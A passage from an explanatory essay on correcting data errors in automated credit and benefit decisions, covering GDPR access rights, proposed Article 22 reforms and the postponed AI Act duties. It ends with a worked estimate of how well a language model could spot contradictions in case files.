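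A court-appointed expert wanted the company to disclose other people's scores as well, so the customer could test whether the company's explanation was genuine. The Court held that if a company thinks such material contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give it to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

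These rights can take years to enforce. The customer won a final decision in Austria in October 2019, but the enforcement authority rejected her application even though the company had given her nothing more. The Court ruled more than five years after the 2019 decision. Human intervention under Article 22 also offers weak protection against data errors if the employee looks only at the same false record.

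The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that an early draft by the member states had dropped the change.

The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed their position on the wider reform on 21 October 2026. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, the reform would make it simpler for organisations to deal with "unfounded or excessive" requests. Depending on the final wording, this could make it easier to refuse someone's request to check their record. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reported that negotiations would begin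 only once the European Parliament had its own position, so the present GDPR still applies.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including many that assess borrowers, job applicants and benefit claimants. Developers must use training data that are as free of errors as possible. Organisations that use a system must ensure that the input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative. They must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and the system's design must let those people override its output.

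The AI Act's duty on input data does not expressly require each fact to be true. If a bank mistakenly records a namesake's default against a loan applicant, that default is still relevant to the loan and may look like the rest of the bank's data. The GDPR has to fill this gap. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, confirms that data protection law continues to apply alongside the Act.

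These high-risk duties are not yet in force. The European Union has postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 and will now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review lists credit assessment and employment among the uses with the 2027 date.

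Systems already on the market by the relevant date can stay in use without meeting the new requirements until their design changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling the same model. The original Act set a separate deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.

The Act also excludes software that runs only on rules written by people, which probably includes the points rule at Joan's bank. Its preamble lists narrow tasks that can be exempt from the high-risk category, including turning free text into structured data and finding duplicates among applications. Miscoding and false matches often arise in these two steps. The exemption isn't available if the system profiles people, and a provider that relies on it must document its reasons.

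### Can software review the file?

A language model can compare forms, letters and bank statements with the coded record. How well this works depends on what the file contains, as Joan's application shows.

| Error | What is in the file | What a careful model could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong employment code | Her form says "permanent", the code says "casual" | The two disagree |
| Namesake's default | The account dates from 1999, when Joan was 14 | The account can't be hers |
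| Paid store card | The bureau's report and the shop's ledger both show an open debt | Nothing |
| Paid store card | The same two documents and her March bank statement | She paid the debt |

Recent studies of related tasks fit this pattern. The 2025 coding model that reread the doctor's note before choosing a code did better because the note gave it an independent check. In the 2026 tests, the falsified vote record passed every automatic check. A language model would probably have missed the falsification too, because nothing in the record contradicted it.

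A model can also introduce errors, as when coding models produced made-up diagnoses. The 2026 simulation of checks on American food-benefit cases is more directly relevant, but it assumed the accuracy of the model's warnings instead of measuring it. A stronger test would use real case files with known errors, remove the document that contradicts the error from half of them, and check whether the model reports that the evidence is insufficient.

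If a model reads every file and few contain a contradiction, most of its alarms can be false, just as most of a benefits agency's flags can be. A much larger share of its alarms will be right if it reads only cases that other software has already flagged, because errors are more common there. Suppose that of 1,000 of the council's flags, 220 are wrong, and 132 of those have a document in the file that contradicts the flag. A model that finds 90% of real contradictions and raises a false alarm on 2% of the other files will raise about 119 correct alarms and 17 false ones, so 87% of its alarms will be right. The check costs a few pence per file, so it is well worth doing.

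The clerk should still consult a second source for the 864 files in which the model found no contradiction. About 101 of those flags, or nearly 12%, are wrong. Acting on all 864 without checking would cause about £23 of expected harm per flag, while each check costs £10. The council and its staff may still want to skip the check, because it is easy to read "no contradiction found" as "the record is true".

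The law also limits how far software can replace the reviewer. A language model can't provide the human intervention that the GDPR requires. The US matching law leaves more room, because it now requires only that "the agency" verify a match, while the 1988 text required an officer or employee to do so. Even so, a model can't independently verify the matched record just by rereading it. It would need access to another source, such as the payslip or the court file.
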